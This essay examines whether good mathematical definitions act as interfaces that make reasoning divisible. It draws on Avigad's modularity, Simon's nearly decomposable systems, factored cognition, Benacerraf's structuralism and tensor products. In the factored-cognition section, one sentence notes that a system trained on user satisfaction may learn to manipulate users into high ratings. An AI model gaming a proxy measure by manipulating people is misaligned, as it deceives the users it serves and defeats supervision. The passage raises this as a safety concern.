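# Mathematical concepts as interfaces: whether good definitions make reasoning divisible, and who can make the definitions

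## What an interface is, and why it matters for dividing up reasoning

An interface is what the rest of a system may rely on about one of its parts. For example, the owner of a refrigerator turns a knob and expects a compartment to get colder, without thinking about compressors or air ducts. In software, the interface of a piece of code describes what it takes in and what it gives back, and programmers can use the code knowing only that description. Mathematicians do something similar when they apply a theorem whose proof they have never read.

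A bad interface forces its users to learn what lies behind it. *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource* (Wentworth, 2020) retells a story by the designer Don Norman, who once owned a refrigerator with two compartments and two controls, one labelled "freezer" and the other "refrigerator". The refrigerator had only one thermostat and one cooling unit. One control adjusted the thermostat, and the other changed how much of the cold air went to each compartment, so turning either control affected both compartments. Suppose the unit supplies ten units of cooling and sends six to the freezer and four to the fresh food. An owner who wants eight in the freezer, and still four for the fresh food, has to raise the total to twelve and the freezer's share from three fifths to two thirds. Nobody could work that out from the labels. A small controller behind the knobs could do the calculation, and the owner could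 then set the freezer without thinking about the fresh food.

The logician Jeremy Avigad (2017), in *Modularity in mathematics*, argues that mathematical knowledge has the same kind of structure as well-designed software, and that this structure explains much of what makes some definitions and theories better than others. Avigad calls a complex system modular to the extent that it has four features:

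- The system consists of parts, or modules, with dependencies between them.
- People can describe each module by its function in the whole, without saying how it works inside.
- Dependencies between modules are few, and precise specifications govern them. These specifications are the interfaces.
- Dependencies inside a module may be complicated, but they are invisible from outside. Programmers call this information hiding, or encapsulation.

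Norman's refrigerator has parts that its owner can describe by function (one freezes, one chills), but it fails on the last two points. Modularity is a matter of degree and depends on how one describes the system. For example, a biologist and someone studying social networks would describe a human being as different systems.

Avigad gives the example of a short program that computes the distance between two points by calling a square-root routine. The program's author needs to know only that the routine returns a good approximation to the square root. Someone can replace the routine with a faster one and the program will still work. Avigad likewise treats the statement of a theorem as the interface to its proof. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anyone can use that fact knowing only the statement and that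 a proof exists. Mathematics would be unworkable, Avigad observes, if every use of a theorem meant going through its proof again. Definitions can also spare people the underlying details, as Avigad shows with congruences and Fermat's little theorem. A local proof uses only the stated properties of its objects, without unpacking their definitions.

Avigad collects several benefits of modular design from the literature, including easier understanding, easier repair and reuse. The benefit that matters most for dividing up reasoning is independence, meaning that different people in different places can build different modules at the same time.

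### Simon's nearly decomposable systems

Avigad traces these ideas to the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) described "nearly decomposable" systems, whose parts interact strongly within each subsystem and only weakly across subsystems, though he never used the word "modular" in that essay.

Simon's illustration is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms are well but imperfectly insulated, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, every cubicle has a different temperature. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at almost one temperature. A table of numbers rᵢⱼ describes the heat flow, where rᵢⱼ is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per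 degree of difference. The number is zero where two cubicles share no wall, large where they share a partition inside a room, and smaller than some bound ε where a wall between rooms separates them. Listing the cubicles room by room puts all the large numbers in square blocks along the diagonal.

In systems with such a table, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. Once the cubicles in a room have reached the same temperature, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building, and the room's average temperature serves as its interface. Simon cautioned that almost none of the systems one could imagine are nearly decomposable, even though such systems are common in nature.

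Simon also gave a reason why such structure pays, in a parable about two watchmakers. Tempus and Hora both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep telephoning. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable sub-assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and makes a watch from ten of the larger ones, so a telephone call costs only a few parts' worth of work. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus finishes an attempt with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 44 times in a million. Hora has 111 sub-assemblies to complete but succeeds nine times out of ten at each. Simon estimated that Tempus needs about four thousand times as long per watch. (Counting the expected steps exactly gives a ratio nearer two thousand, which hardly helps Tempus.)

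Simon also applied the parable to thinking. In the search for a difficult proof, a partial result that the searcher can recognise as progress serves as a stable sub-assembly. Opening a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each takes about fifty billion billion attempts on average by blind search. If the lock is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct setting, the average drops to five hundred. The clicks would also let ten people work on one dial each without communicating, whereas with a silent lock none of them could tell when their dial was set correctly.

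Both stories, though, begin after the problem has been divided. Hora has already designed a watch made of subassemblies of about ten parts, and the safe already clicks when a dial is set correctly. Simon's arithmetic shows how much work a good division saves once somebody has it, but not how hard the division was to find.

### Factored cognition and HCH

Some AI safety researchers have based much of their work on the hope that reasoning in general divides this way. Factored cognition is the proposal to solve a hard problem by splitting it repeatedly into short tasks, done by workers who see only their own part. The term comes from Ought, a non-profit that Andreas Stuhlmüller founded to study how machine learning could help people deliberate, according to Open Philanthropy, one of its early funders.

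Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. You have fifteen minutes and a computer to answer a question. You probably couldn't answer one about an unfamiliar branch of physics, because fifteen minutes is too short to learn the field. But you could do far more if you could delegate up to a hundred tasks to copies of yourself during those minutes. Each copy also has fifteen minutes, but runs so fast that its answer comes back at once. If every copy has a hundred helpers too, the second level adds ten thousand workers and the third a million. Ought asked what such a tree could do and what would remain impossible at any size.

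The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had described the limiting case in 2016 and called it HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person who receives a question may put subquestions to a machine, which answers each one exactly as that person would if they also had the machine. The machine therefore acts as a copy of the person, and each copy can consult further copies without end. Nobody could build HCH, but Christiano meant it to specify precisely what a person would conclude after a great deal of careful thought.

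The practical counterpart is iterated amplification, a training method that *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes and tests. A human expert H works with a machine-learning model X. Given a question, H poses a subquestion and X answers it. After several rounds, H combines the answers into a reply to the original question, and X learns to give that reply directly. At first X answers at random and H can handle only easy questions. Once X has learned the easy answers, H can use them to answer slightly harder questions, X learns those answers in turn, and so on. If all goes well, X ends up approximating a very large team of copies of H.

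Breaking questions up was attractive because it offered a way to supervise AI systems. Training a system requires someone who can tell how well it is doing, and for some tasks no one can. Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. People may judge the designs poorly as a whole, and waiting to see which one works takes about ten years per data point. Developers could train on a convenient substitute such as reported user satisfaction, but a system trained hard enough on that measure may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. Alternatively, H can ask which design costs less, which serves particular groups of riders better and what might go wrong, then break each of those questions down until the pieces are small enough for a person to judge. A person who could never check the whole plan might still check every step, and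 so supervise a system more capable than any person. Ought's 2022 primer *Factored Cognition* describes this as supervising the process of reasoning rather than only its final result.

The 2018 experiments supported part of this. In one of the five tasks, a fixed shuffle σ rearranges up to 64 items, and the question is where item x ends up after k shuffles. To find its position after 2k shuffles, one asks where it is after k, and then where an item in that position goes after k more:

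σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)).

Whoever asks the second question needs only the answer to the first, not how it was found. Amplification learned all five tasks almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers. It used between 6,000 and 24,000 worked decompositions per task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled examples. But the researchers had themselves written the rules for splitting the questions, as computer code. They said the experiments gave no evidence about whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

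They still had reasons for optimism. The copies of X have no careers or office politics to distract them, and they can work one after another when a task is hard to do in parallel. The division doesn't have to be efficient either, since X can still learn from ten copies that together do only ten per cent better than one. These are fair points about coordination, but they don't explain how to choose the questions. The transit problem is easy to divide because planners settled long ago on categories such as capacity, waiting time and maintenance cost. Where nobody has yet found the right categories, it is much less clear what H should ask.

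### Two claims, and three meanings of "cannot be divided"

One claim is that a good interface, such as the right definition or specification, lets people prove theorems or write code on one side of it without knowing what lies on the other. A second claim is that nobody can split the conceptual step, which is choosing the definitions and interfaces that later work will use, into small tasks. If both are true, factored cognition can use good concepts but has to get them from somewhere else. If the conceptual step can be split, a tree of short-lived workers could in principle make its own concepts.

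There is some initial reason to take the second claim seriously. Wentworth points out that whole professions, such as tax accountants and contract lawyers, earn their living as interfaces to systems too complicated for everyone else, which suggests that good interfaces are hard to come by. They can take a lot of work in mathematics too. In 2012 a team finished a computer-checked proof of the Odd Order Theorem, a landmark in the theory of finite groups. The team's report, which Avigad co-wrote and quotes, describes getting the underlying libraries of definitions and basic results right as the most time-consuming part of the project. These preparatory theories made up almost 80 per cent of the total length. Still, several people in different places did that work together, so it was divisible in at least some sense, even though it took a lot of time.

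"Cannot be divided" can in fact mean at least three things:

- One person must do it. The definitions fit together only if a single mind holds all of them at once.
- Many people can do it over years with a shared memory, reading and revising one another's work, but they cannot do it through short, isolated tasks.
- No division works at any cost, even with unlimited workers and no concern for waste.

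The shared-memory reading is the most awkward for factored cognition, because it grants that groups can make concepts, but not under the conditions in which Ought's workers operate. The claim that no division works, however much work it takes, is the hardest to defend. People following simple written rules can carry out any computation, so if any program could find a concept, a large enough tree of people could run that program. But the workers would understand nothing of what they were computing, so their approval of each step would provide very little supervision. A more plausible version of the claim is that no division works if each step has to make sense to the person who takes it.

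For each of the ten cases that follow, we ask which of these meanings the evidence supports, if any. If one person invented a concept, that is only weak evidence that one person had to do the work, since usually nobody gave the same problem to a group. If many mathematicians developed a concept over fifty years, that is evidence against needing a single person, but it doesn't show whether the work could have been divided into fifteen-minute pieces.

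## Congruence and Fermat's little theorem: how a definition makes proofs local

Avigad's main examples come from elementary number theory, where the definitions are short enough to examine in full. An integer x divides an integer y if y = xz for some integer z. Two integers x and y are congruent modulo m, written x ≡ y (mod m), if m divides x − y. People use congruence modulo 7 whenever they work out days of the week. Since 1,000 = 142 × 7 + 6, they can ignore the 142 full weeks, and the weekday 1,000 days from now is the same as the weekday six days from now.

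### Two proofs of one congruence

Avigad takes the claim that if x ≡ y (mod m), then x³ + 3x + 7 ≡ y³ + 3y + 7 (mod m), and proves it twice. The direct way is to unpack the definitions. If m divides x − y, then x = y + mz for some integer z. Substituting this for x and multiplying out gives

x³ + 3x + 7 = (y + mz)³ + 3(y + mz) + 7

= y³ + 3y + 7 + m(3y²z + 3ymz² + m²z³ + 3z).

The two expressions differ by a multiple of m, which proves the claim. For example, if x = 7, y = 2 and m = 5, then z = 1 and the two values are 371 and 21. Their difference is 5 × 70, where 70 is the value of the bracket in the last line.

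The other proof starts from two general facts about divisibility. If m divides u and v, it divides u + v, because u = ms and v = mt give u + v = m(s + t). If m divides u, it divides any multiple uw, because u = ms gives uw = m(sw). These facts imply two rules for congruences. Suppose x₁ ≡ y₁ and x₂ ≡ y₂ (mod m).

- Then x₁ + x₂ ≡ y₁ + y₂, because m divides both differences and therefore their sum.
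- Also x₁x₂ ≡ y₁y₂, because m divides (x₁ − y₁)x₂ and y₁(x₂ − y₂), and these add up to x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

Multiplying x ≡ y by itself twice gives x³ ≡ y³, and multiplying it by 3 ≡ 3 gives 3x ≡ 3y. Adding these two congruences and 7 ≡ 7 gives x³ + 3x + 7 ≡ y³ + 3y + 7. This proof is local because it uses only the rules for congruences, not the definitions of "congruent" or "divides".

The definition of "divides" hides z. It requires only that some suitable z exists, and the rules let people work without finding it. In the expansion, z appears in every line, and the calculation ends with an explicit quotient, 3y²z + 3ymz² + m²z³ + 3z. In the proof from rules, explicit quotients appear only in the facts about divisibility, as s + t and sw. The same proof works for every polynomial with integer coefficients, because each is built from x and integers by adding and multiplying. With expansion, a polynomial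 containing x³⁰ would require multiplying out (y + mz)³⁰, and each new polynomial would need its own calculation.

This matters when people divide the work. Suppose three people take one term of the polynomial each. If they use expansion, the people with x³ and 3x both need z, and the person with x³ has to report the quotient 3y²z + 3ymz² + m²z³ so that somebody can add it to the 3z from 3x. With x³⁰ in place of x³, the quotient would have thirty terms. If they use the rules, each person reports only that the two versions of their term are congruent, and whoever combines the reports needs to know nothing else.

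Hiding z does little harm here, because anyone who wants it can compute (x − y)/m. But Avigad points out that the definition of a limit hides how fast a sequence converges, which people doing numerical work often need to know. Mathematicians have to judge what to hide, and they revise those judgements as a theory develops.

The rules also have limits. They cover adding and multiplying but not cancelling. For example, 2 × 1 ≡ 2 × 3 (mod 4), but 1 and 3 are not congruent modulo 4. The rules also do not allow replacing an exponent with a congruent one. Although 4 ≡ 1 (mod 3), 2⁴ = 16 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, while 2¹ leaves remainder 2. Fermat's little theorem gives a different rule for exponents.

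### Euler's proof and the proof by cosets

According to Fermat's little theorem, if a prime p does not divide a, then aᵖ⁻¹ ≡ 1 (mod p). So adding p − 1 to an exponent of a does not change the remainder on division by p.

When p = 7 and a = 2, the powers of 2 leave the remainders 1, 2 and 4 on division by 7, and then 1 again, since 2³ = 8. Multiplying these three by 3, which is not among them, gives the remainders 3, 6 and 5. The two batches include all six nonzero remainders, so 6 is a multiple of the batch size, 3, and 2⁶ = (2³)² must leave the remainder 1. Both proofs that Avigad compares show that the nonzero remainders always fall into equal batches like this.

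Leonhard Euler published a proof of Fermat's little theorem in 1761. Let d be the smallest positive exponent for which aᵈ leaves the remainder 1 on division by p, so that 1, a, a², …, aᵈ⁻¹ leave d different remainders. If d is less than p − 1, some nonzero remainder k is missing from this list. Euler shows that k, ak, a²k, …, aᵈ⁻¹k leave d new ones. If aⁱk left the same remainder as some power aʲ, then p would divide aʲ − aⁱk = aⁱ(aʲ⁻ⁱ − k). (If j is smaller than i, one adds d to j first.) Since p is prime and does not divide a, it would have to divide aʲ⁻ⁱ − k, so k would be the remainder of a power of a, which contradicts the choice of k. A similar calculation shows that the new remainders differ from one another. This part of the proof takes 32 lines in the English translation, and the rest takes another 95.

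The modern proof uses the concept of a group. A group is a set with an associative multiplication, an element 1 that leaves everything unchanged, and an inverse for every element, which multiplies with it to give 1. The nonzero remainders modulo p form a group G, and the powers of a form a smaller group H inside it, which mathematicians call a subgroup. For any k in G, the coset Hk consists of all the products hk with h in H. In the example, H is {1, 2, 4} and the coset of 3 is {3, 6, 5}. The proof then has three steps:

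1. If k lies outside the coset Hr, then Hk and Hr have no element in common. A common element would mean that h₁k = h₂r for some h₁ and h₂ in H. Then k = h₁⁻¹h₂r, which lies in Hr.
2. Every coset has as many elements as H. If h₁k = h₂k, multiplying by the inverse of k gives h₁ = h₂, so different elements of H give different products.
3. Keep choosing elements outside the cosets found so far until nothing in G remains. If this takes n cosets, then G has n times as many elements as H, so p − 1 = dn and aᵖ⁻¹ = (aᵈ)ⁿ ≡ 1 (mod p).

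The argument about cosets uses only the group axioms, so it also works when the elements aren't remainders. It therefore proves Lagrange's theorem, that in any finite group the size of a subgroup divides the size of the whole group. For instance, an equilateral triangle has six symmetries, so no four of them can form a group.

The proof now uses the fact that p is prime only once, to check that the nonzero remainders form a group, whereas Euler has to use it repeatedly in the middle of his calculations. Modulo 6 the nonzero remainders do not form a group, because 2 × 3 leaves 0. The same proof works for a modulus n that is not prime if we use a set of remainders that does form a group, such as those that share no factor with n. If there are φ(n) of them, then aᵠ⁽ⁿ⁾ ≡ 1 (mod n) for every a that shares no factor with n. Modulo 10 these remainders are 1, 3, 7 and 9, so the fourth power of any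 number ending in one of these digits ends in 1, as in 3⁴ = 81 and 7⁴ = 2,401.

Euler also published this generalisation, in 1763, more than a generation before anyone worked with groups. A good enough mathematician could evidently extend the argument without the concept of a group. The concept lets people who meet a new group apply the result without repeating the argument.

The difference in length also calls for some caution. Avigad notes that Euler made no effort to be brief. The modern version relies on standard facts about sets that Euler had to argue through along the way, such as the fact that two sets have the same size if one can pair off their elements.

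### What can serve as an interface

The rules for congruences and the group axioms are different sorts of interface. Avigad describes four kinds in mathematics:

- The type of an object. Anyone who knows that e is a natural number can write e + 7, or apply to e any theorem about all natural numbers.
- The statement of a theorem, which people can use without its proof.
- The public part of a library, meaning the operations and facts that a collection of definitions and theorems offers to its users. A library for the real numbers can offer arithmetic and its laws while hiding how its authors constructed the numbers.
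- An algebraic structure, such as a group, which consists of some operations and the axioms they satisfy. Anyone who checks the axioms in a new case gets every theorem that follows from them.

Someone who only wants to apply a theorem needs just its statement, so they can swap one proof of it for another. But functions of the same type can't always be swapped. Addition and multiplication, for example, both take a pair of natural numbers and return a natural number, but they give different results. To use a function, people need to know some of its properties as well as its type.

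Avigad admits that this makes "interface" a slippery notion, but replies that computer scientists use the word just as loosely without trouble, because they are precise about each mechanism. That seems fair, but with so many kinds of interface, one could describe almost any admired piece of mathematics as modular after the fact. The congruence example is convincing because it identifies one hidden quantity, z, and a calculation that nobody has to do any more.

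Formal rules do not settle which definitions make good interfaces. A proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, can reject a proof that applies an operation to the wrong type of object. As Avigad (2023) points out in *The design of mathematical language*, such systems have rules for which expressions make sense and which inferences are valid, but no rules for which definitions are worth having.

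### Why clearer concepts tend to be reusable

Mathematicians usually praise abstract concepts for their generality. Avigad sees a puzzle in this, because a new concept has to be useful somewhere before anyone can generalise it. Richard Dedekind introduced ideals, which are sets of numbers that replace ordinary factors in number systems where factorisation into primes is not unique. He wanted to improve on Ernst Kummer's earlier theory and was pleased with the result before any other application was in sight. Ideals later became standard tools in algebraic geometry and functional analysis too. The puzzle is whether it is a coincidence that a concept which tidied up one theory turned out to be useful in others.

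Avigad attributes both benefits to the same cause. A clear interface includes only the information that an argument needs. Readers then have less to keep track of, and the argument applies to more cases because it depends on fewer features of each one. For example, the coset proof ignores what the elements of G are, which makes it easier to follow than Euler's and also lets it work for the symmetries of a triangle.

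Another of Avigad's examples suggests that leaving things out is only part of the explanation. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, gives two proofs that the product of two sums of two squares is itself a sum of two squares. One is a line of school algebra:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

This is easy to check, but it leaves the result looking like a coincidence. The other proof uses the numbers a + bi, where a and b are integers and i² = −1. The norm of a + bi is a² + b², and the norm of a product is the product of the norms. The result follows at once, because every sum of two squares is a norm. This proof is clearer, and its idea can be reused. Replacing i with √−2, for example, shows that numbers of the form a² + 2b² multiply in the same way, as in 3 × 11 = 33 = 1² + 2 × 4². But the clearer proof requires more than school algebra, because somebody had to think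 of introducing a new kind of number before anyone could use the norm as an interface.

People also disagree about what is clear. *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (Avigad, 2026) quotes a 1964 letter in which the number theorist Carl Ludwig Siegel complains that Serge Lang's abstract treatment of the subject had "disfigured and made unintelligible" Siegel's own results. Avigad's earlier essay allows for such differences by comparing mathematics to car design. What makes a good car depends on the driver, so engineers instead measure things like fuel consumption and legroom. Mathematics would need similar measures for its definitions.

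### Measuring what a name saves

Avigad offers no precise measure of complexity and relies on intuitions about simplicity. This is a gap because length is the most obvious measure, and the congruence proof from rules is no shorter than the expansion, at least if one counts the lemmas. Avigad replies that other proofs can reuse the lemmas and that each step is easier to check. This is plausible but leaves open how much easier.

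Length is a better guide when definitions build on one another. Suppose T₀ is some expression, T₁ is defined as T₀ + T₀, T₂ as T₁ + T₁, and so on up to T₂₀. Each of these twenty definitions takes one short line, but unfolding T₂₀ completely gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 copies of T₀.

Real mathematics behaves much like this. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) studied Mathlib, a library of nearly half a million definitions and theorems for the proof assistant Lean. For each entry, they counted the words and symbols its author wrote, and the basic terms it would contain if they replaced every name by what it stands for, all the way down. They also recorded its depth, the longest chain of references below it. The written length hardly changes with depth, with medians of roughly 50 to 120 words and symbols, while the unfolded length about doubles with each level.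 One entry of only seven words and symbols unfolds to about 10⁴⁸ terms. The entry with the longest unfolded form, from algebraic geometry, reaches about 10¹⁰⁴.

Names don't always save this much. With names for ten, a hundred, a thousand and so on, anyone can write any number below a million using at most 54 symbols, nine each of six kinds, instead of up to 999,999 strokes. But Aksenov and colleagues prove that among arbitrary strings of letters, some shrink only by a constant factor, even if the number of names grows quite fast with the length of the strings, because there are too many different strings to name. They conclude that the mathematics people value is a thin, compressible part of everything that can be validly deduced. Mathlib is consistent with this, but it contains only what people chose to write down, so it can't show whether anything valuable lies outside the compressible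 part.

Unfolded length has two faults as a measure of what Avigad cares about. It overstates the saving in thought, since the million copies of T₀ are identical and a reader who understands one understands them all. It also treats abbreviations and interfaces alike, although a name that readers have to keep looking up shortens the page without making their reasoning local. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026) measures something closer to this distinction, the number of layers of definition that Lean may have to open to check an expression. For powers of natural numbers it is three, because Lean defines powers by multiplication and multiplication by addition. The median for ordinary definitions in Mathlib is 7 and the maximum is 60. Changing any definition in the chain can make a check fail, even if the expression doesn't mention that definition directly. So, at least for Lean, many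 of these names hide less than they seem to.

### Written proofs and the work of finding them

Avigad's case for modularity concerns definitions, theorems and proofs as people write them down. Avigad acknowledges leaving out methods and intuitions, because philosophers don't yet have good ways to talk about them, but expects them to be modular too because they operate on written mathematics. The later *Mathematical Understanding* goes further and treats understanding as a set of abilities. On this view, someone who understands the concept of a group can recognise groups, produce examples and apply theorems about them. Modularity helps by limiting how much a person has to keep in view at once, much as someone assembling a machine keeps a few parts on the table and the rest on shelves or in a warehouse.

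Other philosophers of mathematics describe understanding differently. Yacin Hamami and Rebecca Morris, for example, hold that to understand a proof is to reconstruct the plan behind it. *Boston Review* remarks of several recent attempts to describe understanding that no two of the philosophers view it in the same way. Avigad, Hamami and Morris do share Henri Poincaré's observation that a person can verify every line of a proof and still not see why the lines come in that order. This is a difficulty for any scheme in which each worker checks one lemma, because three people could each confirm one step of the coset proof without any of them knowing why anyone thought of cosets.

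The bigger gap is between reading a proof and finding one. Avigad begins with reading because it looks easier to analyse, but notes that the two overlap, since readers have to rediscover the small steps that authors leave out. By 2026 Avigad counts the ability to discover a proof as part of understanding it. Discovery includes finding a proof when the statement and definitions are already there, which AI systems can now do for research-level theorems, as Avigad (2026) acknowledges in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*. It also includes the conceptual step of finding the definitions.

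There is some evidence that the definitions can be the harder part. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann connected the prime numbers with what mathematicians now call the Riemann zeta function, and in 1896 others used that connection to prove the prime number theorem, which describes how the primes thin out. Avigad says that writing down a definition can be a substantial achievement. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis recalls a result that was not difficult to state or prove. The hard part was sensing that a theorem of that kind should exist and coming up with a framework in which it was easy to express. Bessis adds that research isn't always like this. Recollections of what was hard are also not strong evidence.

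Even small choices can take a lot of trial and error, as Avigad (2023) reports in *Mathematics and the Formal Turn*. It is natural to number the entries of a list 1 to n, but then joining two lists means renumbering the second. People building formal libraries found it better to allow any finite set of labels. Avigad writes that they often feel such discoveries are both deep and trivial.

Automatic search has had trouble with this too. Logicians have shown that suitable extra definitions and lemmas can make some proofs much shorter, but Avigad says that programs that search by fixed logical rules are bad at finding them, and suggests that machine learning may do better. Aksenov and colleagues hope that compression can guide AI systems towards promising areas, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) contains a similar proposal. If someone could score a proposed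 definition quickly and reliably, many workers could each try a few candidates and keep the best, just as ten people could open Simon's faulty safe by listening for clicks. But hiding z is valuable because of all the later proofs that never mention it. Someone has to write many of those proofs before the score means much, and a worker with fifteen minutes and one candidate definition would not have time to do so.

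## Real numbers and tensor products: describing objects only by what they do

The group axioms fit many objects, from remainders to the symmetries of a triangle. Other axioms fit essentially one object and leave open only what it is made of. The axioms for the real numbers are the most familiar example. The real numbers fill the gaps between the fractions, such as the gap where a number whose square is 2 should be. Mathematicians have two standard ways of building them.

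- A Dedekind cut is a set of rational numbers (whole numbers and fractions) that contains everything below each of its members and has no largest member. It is neither empty nor the set of all rationals. On this construction, √2 is the set of all negative rationals together with every rational whose square is less than 2.
- A Cauchy sequence is a sequence of rationals whose terms eventually stay as close together as anyone requires. Two sequences represent the same real number if the difference between them shrinks to zero. On this construction, √2 is the collection of all sequences equivalent to 1, 1.4, 1.41, 1.414, …

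Cauchy sequences are easy to multiply, term by term, while multiplying cuts requires special rules for negative numbers. But the smallest cut that is at least as large as every cut in a collection is just their union. Avigad points out that most textbooks don't commit to either construction, since the choice makes no difference for most purposes.

Analysis, the theory behind calculus, needs only that the real numbers form a complete ordered field. In an ordered field one can add, subtract, multiply, divide (except by zero) and compare sizes, and the usual laws hold. The field is complete if every non-empty set of numbers that has an upper bound has a least upper bound. The rationals are not complete, because the set of rationals whose square is less than 2 has rational upper bounds but no least one.

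These axioms are enough to prove that 2 has a square root. Let s be the least upper bound of the numbers whose square is less than 2. If s² were less than 2, the square of a slightly larger number would also be less than 2, so s would not be an upper bound. If s² were more than 2, a slightly smaller number would still be an upper bound, so s would not be the least. Therefore s² = 2. The proof is local, since it doesn't depend on whether s is a cut or a collection of sequences.

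Any two complete ordered fields R and R′ also match exactly. Each contains 0 and 1, so it contains 1 + 1 and the other whole numbers, along with a copy of every fraction. Every number in R is the least upper bound of the fractions below it, so we can match it with the least upper bound of the same fractions in R′. This matching preserves sums, products and order, and no other matching does. A reversible match of this kind is called an isomorphism, so mathematicians say the axioms fix the real numbers "up to isomorphism". One person can therefore prove theorems about addition, multiplication and order using cuts while another uses sequences, and each can rely on the other's results.

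The two constructions give different answers to some questions, such as whether ½ is a member of √2, though no theorem of analysis depends on the answer. With cuts, ½ is a member because its square is less than 2, but with Cauchy sequences it is not, because the members of √2 are sequences.

### Does 3 belong to 17?

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf (1965), in *What Numbers Could Not Be*, based an argument on questions like this. Benacerraf imagines two boys, Ernie and Johnny, who learn set theory before arithmetic. Their fathers then tell them which sets the numbers are. Both boys learn that 1 is {∅}, the set whose only member is the empty set. For Ernie, the number after x contains x and all the members of x. For Johnny, it contains only x. So their numbers begin like this:

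Ernie: {∅}, {∅, {∅}}, {∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}}}, …

Johnny: {∅}, {{∅}}, {{{∅}}}, …

The boys agree about sums, products and how many lions are in the zoo. But Ernie can prove that 3 is a member of 17, since each of his numbers contains all the smaller ones. Johnny can prove that it is not, since the only member of his 17 is 16. When they ask people who have used numbers all their lives which of them is right, the people have no answer.

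Benacerraf argues that if 3 is a set, it must be some particular set, and there should be a reason to think it is that one. But the two accounts differ only in ways that don't affect how anyone uses numbers, so he concludes that numbers are not sets. He also argues that numbers are not objects at all, because any objects arranged in the right kind of sequence could serve as the numbers. Arithmetic is instead the study of the structure that all such sequences share. On this view, to be 3 is just to come after 1 and 2 and before 4, 5 and the rest, and there is no further object behind the interface. Philosophers call views of this kind structuralism.

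Benacerraf does add one practical requirement, that people be able to calculate which of two numbers is larger. Suppose someone rearranges the positive whole numbers by alternating between two classes that no program can reliably tell apart. The new sequence still has a first term, a second term and so on, so it has the same structure as the usual one, but nobody could count with it. Isomorphic objects can therefore differ in ways that matter to people who compute with them.

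Some philosophers deny that the choice between Ernie's sets and Johnny's is arbitrary. Ernie's follow a definition by John von Neumann, and Johnny's follow one by Ernst Zermelo. Avron and Grabmayr (2023), in *Breaking the Tie*, argue that mathematical practice favours von Neumann's, and Steinhart, in *Why Numbers are Sets*, concludes that the natural numbers are von Neumann's sets. Steinhart lists the usual reasons, including that each number n is the set of all numbers less than n and that the definition extends smoothly to infinite numbers. These are real advantages and they answer Benacerraf's demand for a reason, but they look like reasons to prefer one implementation rather than reasons to think that numbers are those sets. A programmer can have excellent reasons for choosing a particular square-root routine without thinking that the routine is what a square root is. Benacerraf did not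 object to identifying 3 with a set for the purposes of some theory.

Symmetry causes a different problem for structuralism. If we exchange i and −i throughout the complex numbers, every correct sum and product stays correct. If a number is only its place in a structure, it is hard to say why i and −i are two numbers and not one. This problem does not arise for the real numbers, because there is only one isomorphism between any two versions of them.

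### A universal property

The axioms for the real numbers describe how the numbers relate to one another. A universal property describes a whole object by its maps to or from all other objects. The standard example is the tensor product, which Keith Conrad, in *Tensor Products*, calls the first concept in algebra that makes consistent sense only through such a property.

A vector space is a collection of things, such as pairs of numbers (a, b), that one can add and multiply by ordinary numbers. A map between vector spaces is linear if it preserves both operations. A map that takes two vectors, one from V and one from W, is bilinear if it is linear in each of them while the other stays fixed. For example, the dot product of (a, b) and (c, d), which is ac + bd, is bilinear. Bilinear maps are common but awkward, partly because their outputs may not form a vector space, as those of a linear map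 always do. The tensor product lets one replace every bilinear map with a linear one.

A tensor product of V and W is a vector space V⊗W together with a bilinear map that takes each pair (v, w) to an element v⊗w. It must have the following property: for every bilinear map B from V×W (the set of all such pairs) to a vector space X, there is exactly one linear map L from V⊗W to X with

L(v⊗w) = B(v, w) for all v and w.

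If V and W both consist of pairs of numbers, lists of four numbers will do:

(a, b)⊗(c, d) = (ac, ad, bc, bd).

The dot product then becomes the linear map that adds the first and last entries, and the bilinear map ad − bc becomes the linear map that subtracts the third entry from the second. Not every element of V⊗W has the form v⊗w, though beginners often assume so. For example, (1, 0, 0, 1) would require ac = 1 and bd = 1, so none of the four numbers could be zero, but it would also require ad = 0.

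The property determines everything about the tensor product except what its elements are. Suppose T, with bilinear map b, and T′, with bilinear map b′, both have this property.

1. Since T has the property and b′ is bilinear, there is exactly one linear map f from T to T′ such that b followed by f is b′.
2. Since T′ has the property and b is bilinear, there is exactly one linear map g from T′ to T such that b′ followed by g is b.
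3. Doing f and then g gives a linear map from T to itself that leaves b unchanged. The map that leaves everything in T where it is also does this. The property allows only one such map, so the two are the same.
4. By the same argument, doing g and then f leaves everything in T′ where it is.

So f is an isomorphism, and it is the only one that turns b into b′. This is why people speak of "the" tensor product.

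The same reasoning shows that V⊗W and W⊗V are isomorphic, without looking at the elements of either. Let s be the map from V×W to W×V that swaps the two places, and let t be the bilinear map from W×V to W⊗V. If B is any bilinear map out of V×W, swapping its inputs gives a bilinear map out of W×V, and this swapped map equals t followed by L for exactly one linear map L out of W⊗V. L is therefore also the only linear map for which s, then t, then L gives B. So W⊗V, with the map "s, then t", has the property that defines V⊗W. By the uniqueness result, exactly one isomorphism between V⊗W and W⊗V is compatible with their bilinear maps from V×W. For lists of four numbers, this isomorphism exchanges the two middle entries.

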